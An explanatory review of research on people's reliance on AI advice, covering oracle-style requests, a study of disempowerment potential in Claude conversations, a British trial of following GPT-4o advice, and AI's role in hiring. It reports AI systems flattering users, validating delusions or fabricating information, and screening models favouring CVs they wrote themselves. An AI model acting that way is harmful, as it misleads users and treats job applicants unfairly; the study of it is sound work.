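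After the chat, participants said again which way they were leaning. Those who had made at least one oracle-style request had moved further from their original position than those who had made none. People whose partner was labelled as an AI made more of these requests than those whose partner was labelled as human, but on average they moved no further.

The AI's manner also seems to affect how often people make oracle-style requests. Participants in the AI group described AI with a metaphor before the chat, and those who chose warmer metaphors were more likely to make such requests. The researchers also reanalysed a three-week trial in which 1,015 people used a chatbot that flattered them, one that contradicted them or one that did neither. Oracle-style requests made up 5.4% of messages to the flattering chatbot, 5.5% to the contradicting one and 4.4% to the neutral one. An adviser that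 takes sides, whether for or against the user, may therefore encourage people to ask for verdicts.

### Answers that leave the decision with the user

An AI adviser can answer an oracle-style request without giving a verdict. If someone asks whether to do a PhD, it could give facts about PhD programmes or encourage her to think through what she wants from one. To make such answers more common, Cheng and colleagues tried adding a note to the prompt that the user wanted to work the matter out herself. Separately, they trained four smaller models on pairs of answers, rewarding the one that left more of the judging to the user. Both methods reduced the number of answers that gave a verdict, according to an AI model the researchers used as a judge.

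Users may not welcome the change. When 99 people compared the new answers with the originals and picked the ones they preferred, they chose the new ones 46% of the time. Another 99 people, asked which answers they would prefer if they wanted to reason for themselves, chose the new ones 53% of the time, which is not significantly more than half. A company that goes by immediate preferences would therefore have little reason to offer such answers. The researchers did not test whether receiving the new answers improves people's judgement, so that remains unknown. A straight answer may also be better for someone facing a deadline and a confusing form.

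### Conversations that could distort judgement

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, measured disempowerment potential in 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. A conversation has this potential if it could distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, whether or not it does. They compare it to a visit to the doctor, who controls the patient's access to medicines and much of what the patient understands about their health. The visit could disempower the patient, but whether it does depends on how the doctor behaves.

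The researchers rated each kind of distortion as none, mild, moderate or severe.

| Potential for distortion of | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | The AI lets a minor factual error pass | The AI validates questionable beliefs or gives biased information | The AI confirms delusions or fabricates information |
| Value judgements | The user sometimes asks for the AI's opinion on values | The user regularly treats the AI as the judge of right and wrong | The user systematically hands over moral judgement |
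| Actions | The user seeks direction on minor decisions | The user regularly delegates some significant decisions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life |

The ratings for beliefs depend mainly on what the AI does, while those for value judgements and actions depend largely on what the user does. A user can receive false information without having given up any judgement, so the rows for value judgements and actions are more relevant to the fear behind the loops, which is that people will hand their judgement to AI.

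One Claude model screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest. In tests, the screening kept almost 90% of the conversations with a moderate or severe rating. More than 95% of the stronger model's ratings fell within one level of a human's. This is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, because a rating of moderate counts as agreement even when a person would rate the conversation mild.

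Severe ratings were rare. The most common was severe potential for distorted beliefs, at 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 with this rating. Severe potential for distorted value judgements and for distorted actions each appeared in 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 conversations.

Moderate or severe potential of any kind was much more common in conversations about personal matters. It appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health, but in under 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of use. An average over all conversations is therefore a poor measure of the risk to someone who mainly talks to a chatbot about her marriage.

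When users handed over actions to the AI, they most often had it write complete scripts for them. In one group of conversations, users came back 50 to 100 times for ready-to-send romantic messages and instructions on how many hours to wait before replying. Some users later said they had sent such messages and regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me".

Sharma and colleagues found signs that users' actions had actually been distorted in 0.018% of conversations, and their beliefs in 0.048%. They detected no actual distortion of value judgements. They regard these figures as lower bounds because they could see harm only if the user revealed it in the same conversation. Most users whose beliefs had been distorted still held those beliefs, so they saw no reason to regret or report them.

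### Vulnerability and dependency

The study also rated how dependent on the AI users seemed and how vulnerable they seemed, with vulnerability covering acute distress and major life disruption. About 1 conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability. The more vulnerable or dependent the user seemed, the more often the conversation had moderate or severe disempowerment potential. Among conversations with that potential, signs of actual harm were also more common for these users.

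The social loop would produce this pattern, but part of it may come from how the researchers measured it. They used the same AI model to assess both the user's state and the potential for distortion, from the same text. The definitions also overlap, since a user who takes many problems to the AI counts as dependent, and a user who hands over many decisions counts as having severe potential for distorted actions. People in crisis also tend to write at length about personal matters, which gives the model more to flag.

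Some of the most dependent users asked Claude before doing almost anything, even whether to shower or eat first, and worried about reaching their message limit. About a quarter of the users with moderate or severe dependency seemed to have no working support from other people. Most had partial support. A smaller group had strong support but still relied heavily on the AI, so losing other sources of advice cannot be the only way people become dependent.

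These descriptions come from AI-written summaries of groups of similar conversations, made with an Anthropic tool then called Clio. In its appendix to *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), Anthropic warns that such summaries sometimes "assume the worst", partly because the tool's instructions favour clear descriptions of harm. It also warns that a question with no option for "nothing notable" will overstate how often things go wrong. Sharma and colleagues' scale includes "none", so these warnings apply more to their vivid descriptions than to their rates.

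### A rise over time, and higher approval

Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Conversations about risky subjects became more common, but this does not fully explain the rise, because the rate also rose within those subjects.

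The researchers offer several other explanations. As models improved, users may have had fewer simple failures to complain about, so that personal conversations made up a larger share of those they rated. Different people may have been giving ratings, or users may have become more willing to disclose their troubles. New Claude models came out shortly before the sharpest increase and may have contributed, but the rise took months, whereas a new model alone should have caused a sudden jump. If the social loop were the explanation, users' lives would really have been getting more troubled. Sharma and colleagues consider this unlikely, since they would not expect hardship in the population to follow such a clear trend. Rated conversations are too unusual a sample to settle the question.

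Users gave a thumbs up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion than to other conversations. Approval was well below average when users had acted on the AI's words and shown signs of regret, but above average when they had adopted false beliefs. People therefore seem to rate advice poorly when they can see it has gone wrong, but favourably when it has misled them without their knowledge.

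If companies train models to earn approval, these ratings could produce advisers that encourage reliance. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a preference model, which scores answers during training to steer an AI towards those people like. In 360 artificial conversations designed to elicit disempowering answers, choosing the answers that the preference model scored highest barely changed the rate of disempowering ones. Training of this kind may therefore do little to encourage or prevent the problem.

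### Who keeps the direction

Shao, Zhao and colleagues at Stanford University (2026) report more reassuring results in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*. They analysed 249,834 Claude conversations from April and May 2026, using a scale of how much the human drives the work. The person led and the AI assisted in 72% of conversations, while the AI worked alone or with minimal human input in 18.2%. The AI took over most often in routine production, including 58.7% of conversations about making slide decks, but did so in only 4.9% of those about personal medical guidance.

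These figures are good evidence against the idea that most users passively hand things over to AI. They are weaker evidence about whether users hand over their judgement, because a person can direct a conversation and still ask for a verdict. Suppose Denise described her savings, her husband's objections and both job offers, corrected the chatbot twice, and then asked it which offer to take. An observer could still reasonably say she had led throughout.

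People also tended to rework the AI's output. In conversations about trivial tasks, they mainly adapted it in 46% and used it unchanged in 21%. In the most serious category, which includes irreversible decisions and those with major legal or financial effects, they adapted it in 52% and used it unchanged in 13%. Adapting was more common, at 60%, for tasks one step less serious. People also critiqued the output less in the most serious category than in the one below it, and asked for explanations more. Shao and colleagues worry that human oversight weakens where it matters most. But asking what a contract clause means before signing is also a way of being careful, and someone without legal training may have no better way to check it.

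Researchers found that Claude was actively teaching in 67% of the conversations they assessed. This could weaken the personal loop, but they did not test whether anyone learned.

The Stanford team chose its own questions, and Anthropic could check the findings only for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy. But the researchers saw only Claude's answers to their questions, sorted into groups, and never the conversations themselves. They had refined each question on ten conversations from WildChat until the labels matched their own on all ten, which does not show how accurate the labels would be on new conversations. Anthropic found that some of its outside partners' questions worked well on WildChat but produced misleading categories on Claude data. The 72% is better treated as a sign that people usually lead than as a precise measurement.

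### Before and after the chat

Records of conversations usually don't show whether users followed the AI's advice, because the conversations end before the users act. A user may reply "perfect, I'll send this" and then not send it, or argue with the chatbot and do what it suggested a week later. To find out, researchers have to follow up with users, as a British trial of personal advice did. They would also have to test users without AI to tell whether they had become worse at making decisions.

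Transcripts also don't show whom people would have asked instead. In Anthropic's sample of guidance-seeking conversations, 22% of users mentioned other sources of support, such as family, professionals or websites, but the rest may have had such support without mentioning it. Some told Claude they were using AI because they could not reach or afford a professional, so the chatbot was not replacing one. Other people may be using AI instead of asking a friend. Among people who donated their chats to Cheng and colleagues, 65% said they turned to AI for personal questions because it was faster or easier than asking a person, and 58% because it felt less judgmental.

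The link from disruption to reliance is the hardest to see in a transcript. One donor described it, saying they tend to let AI decide "when I'm under stress, or facing big decisions" but want to work things out for themselves once life returns to normal. This donor's reliance falls when the trouble passes, whereas under the personal loop it would persist.

Conversations about a lost job often do not show whether AI played a part in the loss. Even if they always did, the records would leave out people who lost similar jobs and turned to family or friends instead of a chatbot.

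## A British trial of whether people follow AI advice

In July 2025, a team led by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, began a trial of 2,302 adults who were broadly representative of the British population. The trial followed up with people after they had talked to a chatbot. The team's paper, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, reports that about three-quarters of those who discussed a personal problem later said they had followed the AI's advice. This is fairly good evidence that people act on AI advice, but much weaker evidence that they depend on it.

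### How the trial worked

Participants first chose to talk about health, careers or relationships. To help them settle on an issue, they answered 16 questions, such as whether they often had difficulty sleeping or thought they had chosen the wrong career. They then had a 20-minute text conversation with GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. The researchers told them that the advice came from an AI and that they should treat it with caution.

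The researchers randomly assigned participants to nine groups. In eight of them, participants discussed their issue with GPT-4o, and the researchers varied whether its instructions included detailed safety guidance, asked for specific practical steps, and contained the participant's personal details and questionnaire answers. Each of these eight groups had a different combination of the three options. The ninth group, the control, talked to GPT-4o about a hobby or interest.

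Everyone filled in questionnaires about mood and well-being before and straight after the conversation. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of them repeated the questionnaires and said whether they had followed the advice.

### How many people followed the advice

In the eight advice groups, 75.6% of participants said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% in the control group. People in the control group had not brought a problem to the chatbot, but GPT-4o still gave them about 0.4 pieces of advice per exchange.

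The 75.6% is a poor measure of how far people trust AI with serious personal matters, because most people in the control group, who discussed hobbies, also said they had followed the chatbot's suggestions. The suggestions may have been easy to follow, or some participants may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. The trial cannot separate these explanations because it relied on participants' own reports of what they did.

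Talking about a personal problem instead of a hobby raised the share of people who said they followed the AI's advice by 16 percentage points (95% interval 10 to 22). Part of this increase may be because the AI gave much more advice to people discussing personal problems. The researchers also recorded following only as yes or no. If a chatbot told Denise to go to bed earlier, update her CV and ring her old manager, and she only went to bed earlier, she could truthfully answer yes.

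The trial also did not measure what people would have done without any conversation. Someone who chooses to discuss exercise is probably already thinking about doing more of it. People who said straight after the conversation that they intended to follow the advice were much more likely to report later that they had followed it, but they may have already planned to do so, or the AI may have persuaded them.

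### Which advice people followed

Personalisation was the only one of the three instructions that clearly affected how many people followed the advice. When GPT-4o had people's personal details, 77.7% followed its advice, compared with 73.6% when it did not. The difference is small, with a 95% interval of 0.2 to 8 percentage points. Asking the model for specific practical steps made no clear difference.

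73.0% of people followed advice about health, 70.5% about relationships and 64.8% about careers. Only the difference between health and careers was statistically significant. Career advice may be harder to act on within three weeks, because changing jobs usually takes longer than changing a bedtime. The three rates come from an analysis of 1,698 people and are all below the overall rate of 75.6%, so the two calculations must cover different sets of participants.

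People followed advice most often when their problem was of intermediate severity, as measured by a score combining their own rating with an AI model's. Even among those who rated their problem as very severe, 62% said they had followed the advice.

The researchers also had an AI model judge the stakes of the main piece of advice in each conversation, based on how much it would change the person's life, how hard it would be to reverse and how long it would take. People followed high-stakes advice about as often as low-stakes advice, and the rate stayed above 60%. The researchers conclude that users do not adjust their reliance to the possible consequences, and that developers should therefore build in safeguards instead of counting on users to be cautious.

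That conclusion goes further than the evidence. People have reason to follow high-stakes advice less often if it is more likely to be wrong or they have not checked it. The researchers found no sign that harmful advice was more common when the stakes were higher, and they did not measure how much people checked the advice. A man with chest pain who follows a chatbot's advice to see a doctor is not relying on it too much. Most participants raised fairly minor issues, so the trial provides little evidence about decisions such as selling a house. It would be more worrying if people followed good and bad advice equally often, but the researchers could not test this because they filtered out the worst advice.

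Younger people, religious believers and more experienced chatbot users were more likely to follow the advice. The personal loop would produce the link with experience, but the same link would appear if people who find AI advice useful use chatbots more. The link was also weak, with an interval that only just excluded zero.

### Harmful advice and well-being

A second AI model checked each reply before the participant saw it, and GPT-4o had to replace any reply that this model flagged. The researchers later reviewed the flagged replies and judged 0.09% of all replies to be potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants (0.96%) would have seen at least one.

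These rates are low, but they leave out any harmful advice that the filter missed. The researchers trained the filter on ratings from clinicians, counsellors and career coaches, who often disagreed about what was harmful (Cohen's kappa was only 0.11 to 0.35, depending on the subject). They dropped the least consistent raters and the most disputed examples, so the filter's 96% accuracy in tests applies to relatively clear cases, and poor advice about a marriage or a career is often less clear.

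Straight after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem reported lower well-being than those who had talked about a hobby. This difference had disappeared by the follow-up, when people whose AI had their personal details felt slightly better than those whose AI did not, but no better than the control group. About 6–8% of people in every group had worsened on short screening tests for depression or anxiety.

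People who said they had followed the advice improved more than those who had not, but this was equally true in the control group. Personal advice is therefore unlikely to explain the improvement. People who are ready to make changes may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better.

In the trial, personal conversations with an AI did no more for well-being than conversations about hobbies. Every participant talked to an AI, so the trial does not show whether either kind of conversation was better than none. Well-being after three weeks is also a poor test of whether advice was good, because someone who confronts her brother about money may feel worse for a month and still be right to have done it.

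### Why following advice is not dependence

A single session cannot show that a habit is forming. The researchers did not test whether participants went back to an AI with their next problem, or whether they became worse at deciding without one. Following AI advice can even make a person less dependent on AI. In half of the advice groups, the instructions to GPT-4o listed "reaching out to others or professionals" as an example of good practical advice. If Denise rang her old manager because a chatbot told her to, she would count as having followed AI advice even though she had regained a human adviser.

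The trial also had no human adviser, so we can't tell whether 75.6% is unusually high. People might have followed a sensible friend's advice just as often after a 20-minute conversation. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026) compared people who discussed a decision about donating money with an AI chatbot, discussed it with another person, or received no advice. Participants judged the AI more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but also more sycophantic (too ready to agree with or praise them). Yet donation decisions did not differ between the three groups.

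People can therefore rate an AI adviser highly without acting differently, which is a reason for caution about self-reports. But some participants in Cheung's study may still have followed the advice, because the average could stay the same if advisers persuaded some people to give more and others to give less. AI can change what people do in some settings. Evidence Investor's *When AI financial advice misleads by design* (2026) reports that correct choices fell from 64% to 34% when a chatbot promoted the worse of two investment funds. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) reports that AI systems can outperform human experts at changing people's views in short text conversations. Those systems were being used to persuade people, however, and an ordinary adviser may have less effect.

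### Five days of advice

A study by Google DeepMind comes closer to testing whether reliance grows with use. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) analysed data from 992 people who discussed relationships with an AI for 15–20 minutes a day over five days. In one group, the AI kept no information between sessions. In another, it received summaries of earlier conversations, and in a third, it had a profile based on a survey the participant had completed beforehand.

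After each session, participants rated on a seven-point scale whether they would act on that day's advice. Their willingness rose in all three groups. In the group without personalisation, it rose by about 0.08 points per session, or roughly a third of a point over the five days. Participants also came to see the AI as more competent and useful, and felt closer to it. The personal loop would start with changes like these, but they could also occur if people justifiably trusted the AI more as they learned what it could do. The topics also seem to have come in a fixed order, from imagining an ideal relationship on the first day to planning a difficult conversation on the last, so later advice may have been easier to act on.

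Personalisation at first made people less willing to act on the advice, by 0.34 points in the memory group and 0.39 in the profile group. This seems to conflict with the British trial, where personalisation made people slightly more likely to follow advice. But on the first day, the memory group's AI had no earlier conversations to draw on, so something else in its instructions may have made people less willing. The British trial also asked people what they had done, whereas the DeepMind study asked what they would do.

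To test for overreliance, Akbulut and colleagues asked participants to list up to 20 uses for a paperclip and told them they would earn money for each valid one. An AI assistant offered 20 suggestions, half of them impossible, such as extending a wifi signal. Neither form of personalisation led people to accept more of the impossible suggestions. Participants took this test only once, at the end, so it cannot show whether five days of advice had made them less careful. Personalisation also had no effect on participants' confidence in their ability to solve problems.

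The result most relevant to the loop is that participants in the group without personalisation and the memory group became less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice. In the profile group, comfort with asking friends and experts stayed about the same. If such a fall lasted, it could weaken people's human sources of advice. But every group used AI, so the study cannot show that AI caused the fall. People may also feel less comfortable asking a friend without asking any less often.

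### How AI advice compares with a crowd's

Whether people rely on AI too much also depends on how good its advice is compared with what they would otherwise get. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Chahal and colleagues (2026) took 50 requests for help from a Reddit forum about self-discipline. For each, they collected the reply with the most upvotes, another highly rated reply, and answers from GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5. They then asked 161 people with experience of giving advice, such as teachers, human resources staff, coaches and counsellors, to judge the answers without knowing where they came from.

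These raters judged the AI answers more likely to work, clearer, more supportive and better suited to the person asking, and ranked both models' answers above the Reddit replies overall. The gap widened when the researchers asked which advice would do the most good over several months.

This makes it harder to call someone overreliant for taking a chatbot's advice, at least if she would otherwise have asked strangers online. But raters judged how good the advice looked, and nobody followed it to see whether it worked. Presentation may have helped the AI. In a second study using 25 of the requests, the top Reddit replies averaged 113 words and GPT-4o's averaged 191. When an AI expanded the Reddit replies to an average of 317 words, new raters ranked them best overall. A friend who knows the person asking could also have an advantage over strangers on Reddit.

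### What newer models change

GPT-4o was more than a year old when the British trial began, and newer models may give better advice or be more persuasive. A larger version of the trial, dated August 2026, suggests that the main results still hold. According to *AIに人生相談した結果？* (2026), an article on the Japanese personal website ぱふぅ家のホームページ, this version covered 6,474 British adults who talked to GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B or Google's much newer Gemini 3 Pro. Between 75% and 79% of people in the advice groups said they had followed the advice, compared with 55.4% of those who talked about hobbies. None of the three models produced a lasting gain in well-being over the hobby conversations.

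According to ぱふぅ家のホームページ, the filter's initial check flagged 0.33% of replies as potentially harmful, and without the filter 73 people (1.13%) would have seen at least one such reply. This rate is higher than the original 0.09%, but the original figure came from a human review of the flagged replies. If the new figure did not, the increase may not mean that newer models give worse advice.

Kumar and colleagues found that raters scored GPT-4o slightly higher than the newer GPT-5 on everything except sycophancy, where GPT-5 did slightly better. Less flattery could make people less likely to follow advice. In an exploratory analysis of the British trial, people were more likely to follow advice when the AI flattered them more, although the AI's overall level of sycophancy made no clear difference.

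A chatbot's memory of its user could matter more than its intelligence in whether people follow its advice. The British researchers suggest that the 4-point effect they found for personalisation may be a minimum, because commercial chatbots can draw on hundreds of past conversations. The DeepMind study gives some reason to doubt this, because people's willingness to follow advice did not rise significantly faster when the chatbot had memory. But that study covered only five days, which is short compared with years of use.

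### A trial of the loop itself

A trial of the personal loop would have to run for months and test people without AI. Researchers could recruit people, such as jobseekers, who expect to make several important decisions in the next six months, and randomly assign them to four groups. One group would get an AI adviser that answers directly. Another would get the same adviser, but would have to write down their decision and reasons before seeing its answer. A third would get a human adviser by text message. The researchers would pay the fourth to avoid AI for personal decisions and use whatever other help they normally would.

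The comparison between the two AI groups matters most, because both would get the same advice but only one would keep practising its own judgement. If lost practice causes the loop, people who only received answers should become worse at deciding alone, while those who first wrote down their own decisions should not.

The researchers could measure whether people followed the advice by checking records, such as which jobs they applied for, instead of relying on memory. They could measure ability by testing everyone without help at the start, after three months and at the end. The tests would need defensible answers, such as which of two loans costs less or what is wrong with a training provider's contract. Some tests should include both good and bad advice, to see whether people can still tell them apart.

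At the end, everyone would face a new set of decisions and could use an AI, ask a human adviser or decide alone, at the same cost. If the loop exists, people whose unaided scores had fallen because of the AI should choose the AI more often. The researchers would also need to measure confidence, which could fall without any loss of ability. If people used AI more but their unaided scores held up, the more likely explanation would be that they found it useful.

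Such a trial would be expensive but not impossibly large. By a standard calculation, detecting a fall of a tenth of a standard deviation in test scores would take about 1,570 people per group, or about 6,300 in total, before allowing for dropouts. The larger version of the British trial had slightly more participants than that, but keeping people in a trial for six months is much harder than getting them to return once after three weeks.

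The social loop affects people collectively, so researchers could test it by offering the AI adviser in some towns and not others. They could then compare how many jobseekers in each town apply for the same kinds of work and how many human advisers stay in business.

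## Careers: AI advice in a job market that AI is changing

Someone who asks a chatbot whether to retrain may need to ask because AI is changing her job prospects. Careers are therefore a natural place to look for the social loop. There is a good deal of evidence on lost work and hiring, but much less on whether people who lose work turn to AI more than others do.

### How much office work AI has disrupted

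The United States has about 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic growth would predict, according to a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo. Irwin and Brown report in *1m+ missing jobs* (2026) that there are about 31.9 million such jobs, compared with the 33.4 million that the 2005–19 trend pointed to. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers say the gap comes from employers not hiring new workers, rather than from layoffs.

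They also caution that AI may not explain the whole gap, because interest rates rose and companies that hired heavily during the pandemic have since cut back. The figures on entry-level work are more direct evidence of AI's effect, because they compare industries. In industries where AI use is widespread, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average, while it hardly changed in the broader economy. The fall is modest, since if entry-level jobs had averaged 20% of postings, they would now make up 18.4% to 19.4%.

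Graduates may have fared worse. *Graduating into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, estimated each college major's exposure to AI from the tasks in the jobs its graduates typically took before AI tools spread. Among new graduates with the most exposed majors, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors.

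The Economic Policy Institute argues in *Class of 2026* that AI exposure does not appear to be driving the weak graduate job market. The share of recent graduates in jobs that do not require a degree has risen only slightly in three years and remains lower than in 2017. The most exposed graduates could still be doing badly without moving the average much. Employers may also have changed jobs instead of cutting them. Fortune (2026) describes data from the consultancy PwC suggesting that entry-level jobs still exist but now demand more senior skills.

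Denise, who lost her job, may therefore be less typical of this disruption than a graduate who applies for a hundred jobs and never gets one. The graduate has no former manager to ask for advice and no experience in judging which advice to trust.

### Who asks AI about careers, and how worried they are

About a quarter of the requests for personal guidance in Anthropic's sample of Claude conversations were about careers. In a survey described in *1 in 3 Americans ask ChatGPT to help them find a new job*, 47% of those who said AI was playing a part in a job or career change used it to research openings, and 43% used it to draft CVs and cover letters. For 18%, it suggested a career they had not considered.

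The "1 in 3 Americans" in that title is hard to believe. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, found that 44% of US adults used ChatGPT in February 2026, up from 34% the year before. For the title to be right, nearly every user in 2025 would have had to use it to look for work. The "1 in 3" is more plausibly a share of the workers surveyed.

*Rejected for a job?* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which one in three candidates told an AI about a rejection before telling their partner, though this does not mean that they avoided telling their partner. It also describes jobseekers asking chatbots whether a rejection was their fault. A chatbot usually cannot answer that reliably, because it has no information about the other applicants or the employer's reasons.

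In a June 2026 poll covered by TechRadar, 71% of US adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, up from 64% in 2024. Among adults under 30, the share rose from 61% to 73%, according to the Pew Research Center's *Young adults are now just as likely as those 30 to 64*. Gottfried and colleagues found that adults under 30 were more likely than older adults to expect AI to affect them badly. Younger people also use chatbots more, so expecting harm from AI evidently does not stop people from using it.

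People seem to fear for other people's jobs more than for their own. Anthropic surveyed about 9,700 regular Claude users in 2026, and 10% thought they were likely to lose their job within a year. Of these, 38% gave AI as a reason, or about 4% of everyone surveyed. But over a third of respondents put the chance of a junior colleague losing their job above 60%. The sample was far from representative, since about 30% worked in computing or mathematics and only 12% were women.

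In the same survey, the users who most often handed over whole tasks to Claude were the most optimistic about their pay and their chances of finding a new job. This does not fit the simple explanation that fear drives people to rely on AI. But optimists may be more willing to delegate, and handing over a task at work is different from asking which career to choose.

### How the hiring spiral works

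In hiring, when employers or applicants use AI, they can give the other side a reason to use it too. This starts with cover letters, which used to be informative partly because they were tedious to write. According to a theory that the economist Michael Spence published in 1973, effort can signal ability if able people find it easier. A programmer who understands a job can quickly write a specific letter about it, while a weaker programmer finds this harder and is less likely to bother. If AI writes a specific letter for either of them in seconds, the employer can no longer use the letter to tell them apart.

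Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, tested this with 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 small coding jobs on the online marketplace Freelancer.com. An AI model gave each application a total score from 0 to 18, based on nine criteria such as whether the applicant had read the details of the post and whether the English was clear. The five criteria about tailoring to the job counted double. Galdin and Silbert then estimated how much an applicant would have had to cut their price to improve their chances as much as a better score did.

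| Coding jobs on Freelancer.com | Before ChatGPT's release | After ChatGPT's release |
|---|---|---|
| Average applications per job | 28.9 | 62.7 |
| Average score, out of 18 | 5.2 | 7.5* |
| Average time from opening the post to applying | 1.47 minutes | 1.08 minutes* |
| Price cut worth as much as a one-standard-deviation better score | $26 | $15* |

*Applications for jobs posted after 26 March 2024.

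After ChatGPT's release, job applications became more tailored, took less time to write and had less influence on hiring. Before ChatGPT, applicants who spent longer on their applications tended to tailor them more and were more likely to complete the job well. Among applications written with the site's AI tool, those that took longer tended to be less tailored.

AI may have caused only part of the rise in applications per job. Applications per job doubled because the average worker sent 23% more applications, while the data also included 46% more workers and 17% fewer jobs. AI may have drawn in some of the new workers by making it easier to apply. Employers could not keep up with the increase. They seriously considered about 17 applications per job, up from about 12, but the share of applications they considered fell by about 14 percentage points.

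*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) examines the same site before and after April 2023, when it gave some paying members a tool that wrote cover letters with one click. After the launch, the correlation between a letter's tailoring and the applicant's chance of hearing from the employer fell by 52%. It also fell for letters written without the tool, because employers could not see who had used it. Workers who still wrote every letter by hand therefore got less for their effort, so other applicants' use of AI made it harder for them to do without it.

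Employers began to give more weight to applicants' records. The correlation between a worker's reputation score, which reflects past work on the site, and being contacted rose by 22%. But a large employer with thousands of applications from strangers may use AI to screen them, which would give applicants another reason to use AI.

In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025), researchers took 2,245 human-written CVs from before AI tools became common, had several language models write their own versions, and asked the models to choose between versions. Across the major models, the measured bias towards a model's own version over the human one ranged from 67% to 82%, even after the researchers controlled for quality. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, candidates who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally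 qualified people who wrote their own CVs. The disadvantage was largest in fields such as sales and accounting.

Suppose 100 equally qualified people compete for 10 places on a shortlist. If nobody uses AI, each has a 10% chance. If half of them use the same AI model as the employer, and this makes them 60% more likely to succeed than the rest, their chance rises to 12.3% and the others' chance falls to 7.7%. Once everyone uses it, each person's chance is back to 10%, but anyone who stopped using it alone would have a lower chance than the rest.

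An applicant who uses AI may not need to guess which model the employer uses. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 strongly preferred CVs they had written to human ones, but did not consistently prefer them to CVs by other models. DeepSeek-V3 did consistently prefer its own to those of other models. Employers can also weaken the spiral by telling the screening model to ignore where a CV came from, or by combining its vote with those of smaller models. These methods reduced the bias against human writing by 17% to 63%. Xu and colleagues tested models first released in 2023 and 2024, so the effect could be quite different in size in current models.

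The evidence supports several parts of the spiral, but none of these studies covers all of it. Freelancer.com ranked applicants by reputation, not with a language model, and the CV experiment simulated the employers. It is unclear how many employers adopted AI screening because of AI-written applications, or how many applicants then used AI because of the screening.

### An arms race in paperwork, or dependence of judgement

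Most of this is an escalating competition in paperwork. An applicant can have AI write forty cover letters and still decide for herself which jobs to apply for and which offer to take. She uses AI because her rivals do, and would use it even if her own writing were excellent. Unlike the personal loop, the hiring spiral can continue without anyone losing ability. It resembles the social loop, except that people come to depend on AI for wording rather than advice.

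Writing an application letter can, however, help people decide whether they want a job. Someone who spends an evening explaining why she wants it may discover that she doesn't. Applicants on Freelancer.com had little of this reflection to lose, since the median applicant took about 42 seconds even before ChatGPT, but applicants for permanent jobs may have more.

Judgement also still seems to help applicants who use AI. Cui and colleagues found that workers submitted most AI-written letters with little or no editing. When a worker spent one standard deviation longer than usual for them on a draft, the chance of an offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, about two-thirds of the average offer rate for AI-assisted letters. People may take more care over jobs that suit them, which would explain part of the difference.

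Employers may be handing over more judgement to AI than applicants are. An employer who lets a model cut 500 applicants to 20 without checking any of the other 480 has delegated a consequential decision. The employer never meets the rejected applicants, so the model's mistakes are hard to notice. Those applicants often don't learn why they were rejected, and some may then ask a chatbot what they did wrong. AI screening could in this way lead to reliance on AI advice, although this is a conjecture.

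### What an AI can know about jobs that do not exist yet

Careers advisers have to predict demand for work several years ahead, and AI has made this harder for both human and AI advisers. *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026) describes three scenarios that Anthropic published for the US job market, with very different levels of disruption. *Traditional labor market data isn't keeping up with jobs* (Brookings) notes that conventional data can miss jobs that emerge from new technologies. A chatbot that searches the web can find current vacancies, but it cannot look up how many there will be when a two-year course ends.

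Denise's chatbot suggested medical billing. In *Workforce in motion*, a report from the consultancy McKinsey, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) expect much of the job growth over the next decade to be in healthcare, and much of the decline in office and administrative support. Medical billing is office work in healthcare, so the advice could look sound based on the industry but poor based on the tasks. A good answer would explain this conflict and suggest cheap ways to find out more before she paid the course fee, such as asking local clinics whom they had hired recently.

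An AI adviser may be more useful on facts that change slowly, such as licensing requirements. Ramírez and colleagues estimate that about 11 million American workers (range 6 to 16 million) may need to leave declining occupations. Only about one in seven could move into a growing job with little or no retraining, and about 85% of growing jobs require a credential or certificate. A chatbot can tell someone who has worked in one trade for twenty years which licence a new job requires, how long it takes to earn and what it costs, and the user can check the answer with the licensing body.

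AI can also give bad career advice by being too agreeable. Anthropic gives the example of a chatbot telling someone that quitting a job tomorrow without a plan "sounds like the right call". Anthropic found such sycophancy in 9% of all guidance conversations but did not single out careers as especially prone to it.

Users would find it harder to notice uniform advice, which could crowd people into the same occupation. The evidence of uniformity comes from CVs and does not show that models recommend the same careers to everyone. Xu and colleagues warn that applicants could become locked into the CV style that the dominant models favour. Researchers could test for uniform career advice by giving several models the same work history many times and counting the different careers they suggest. They could also change only the name, age or address to see whether the models steer some people towards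 worse-paid work.

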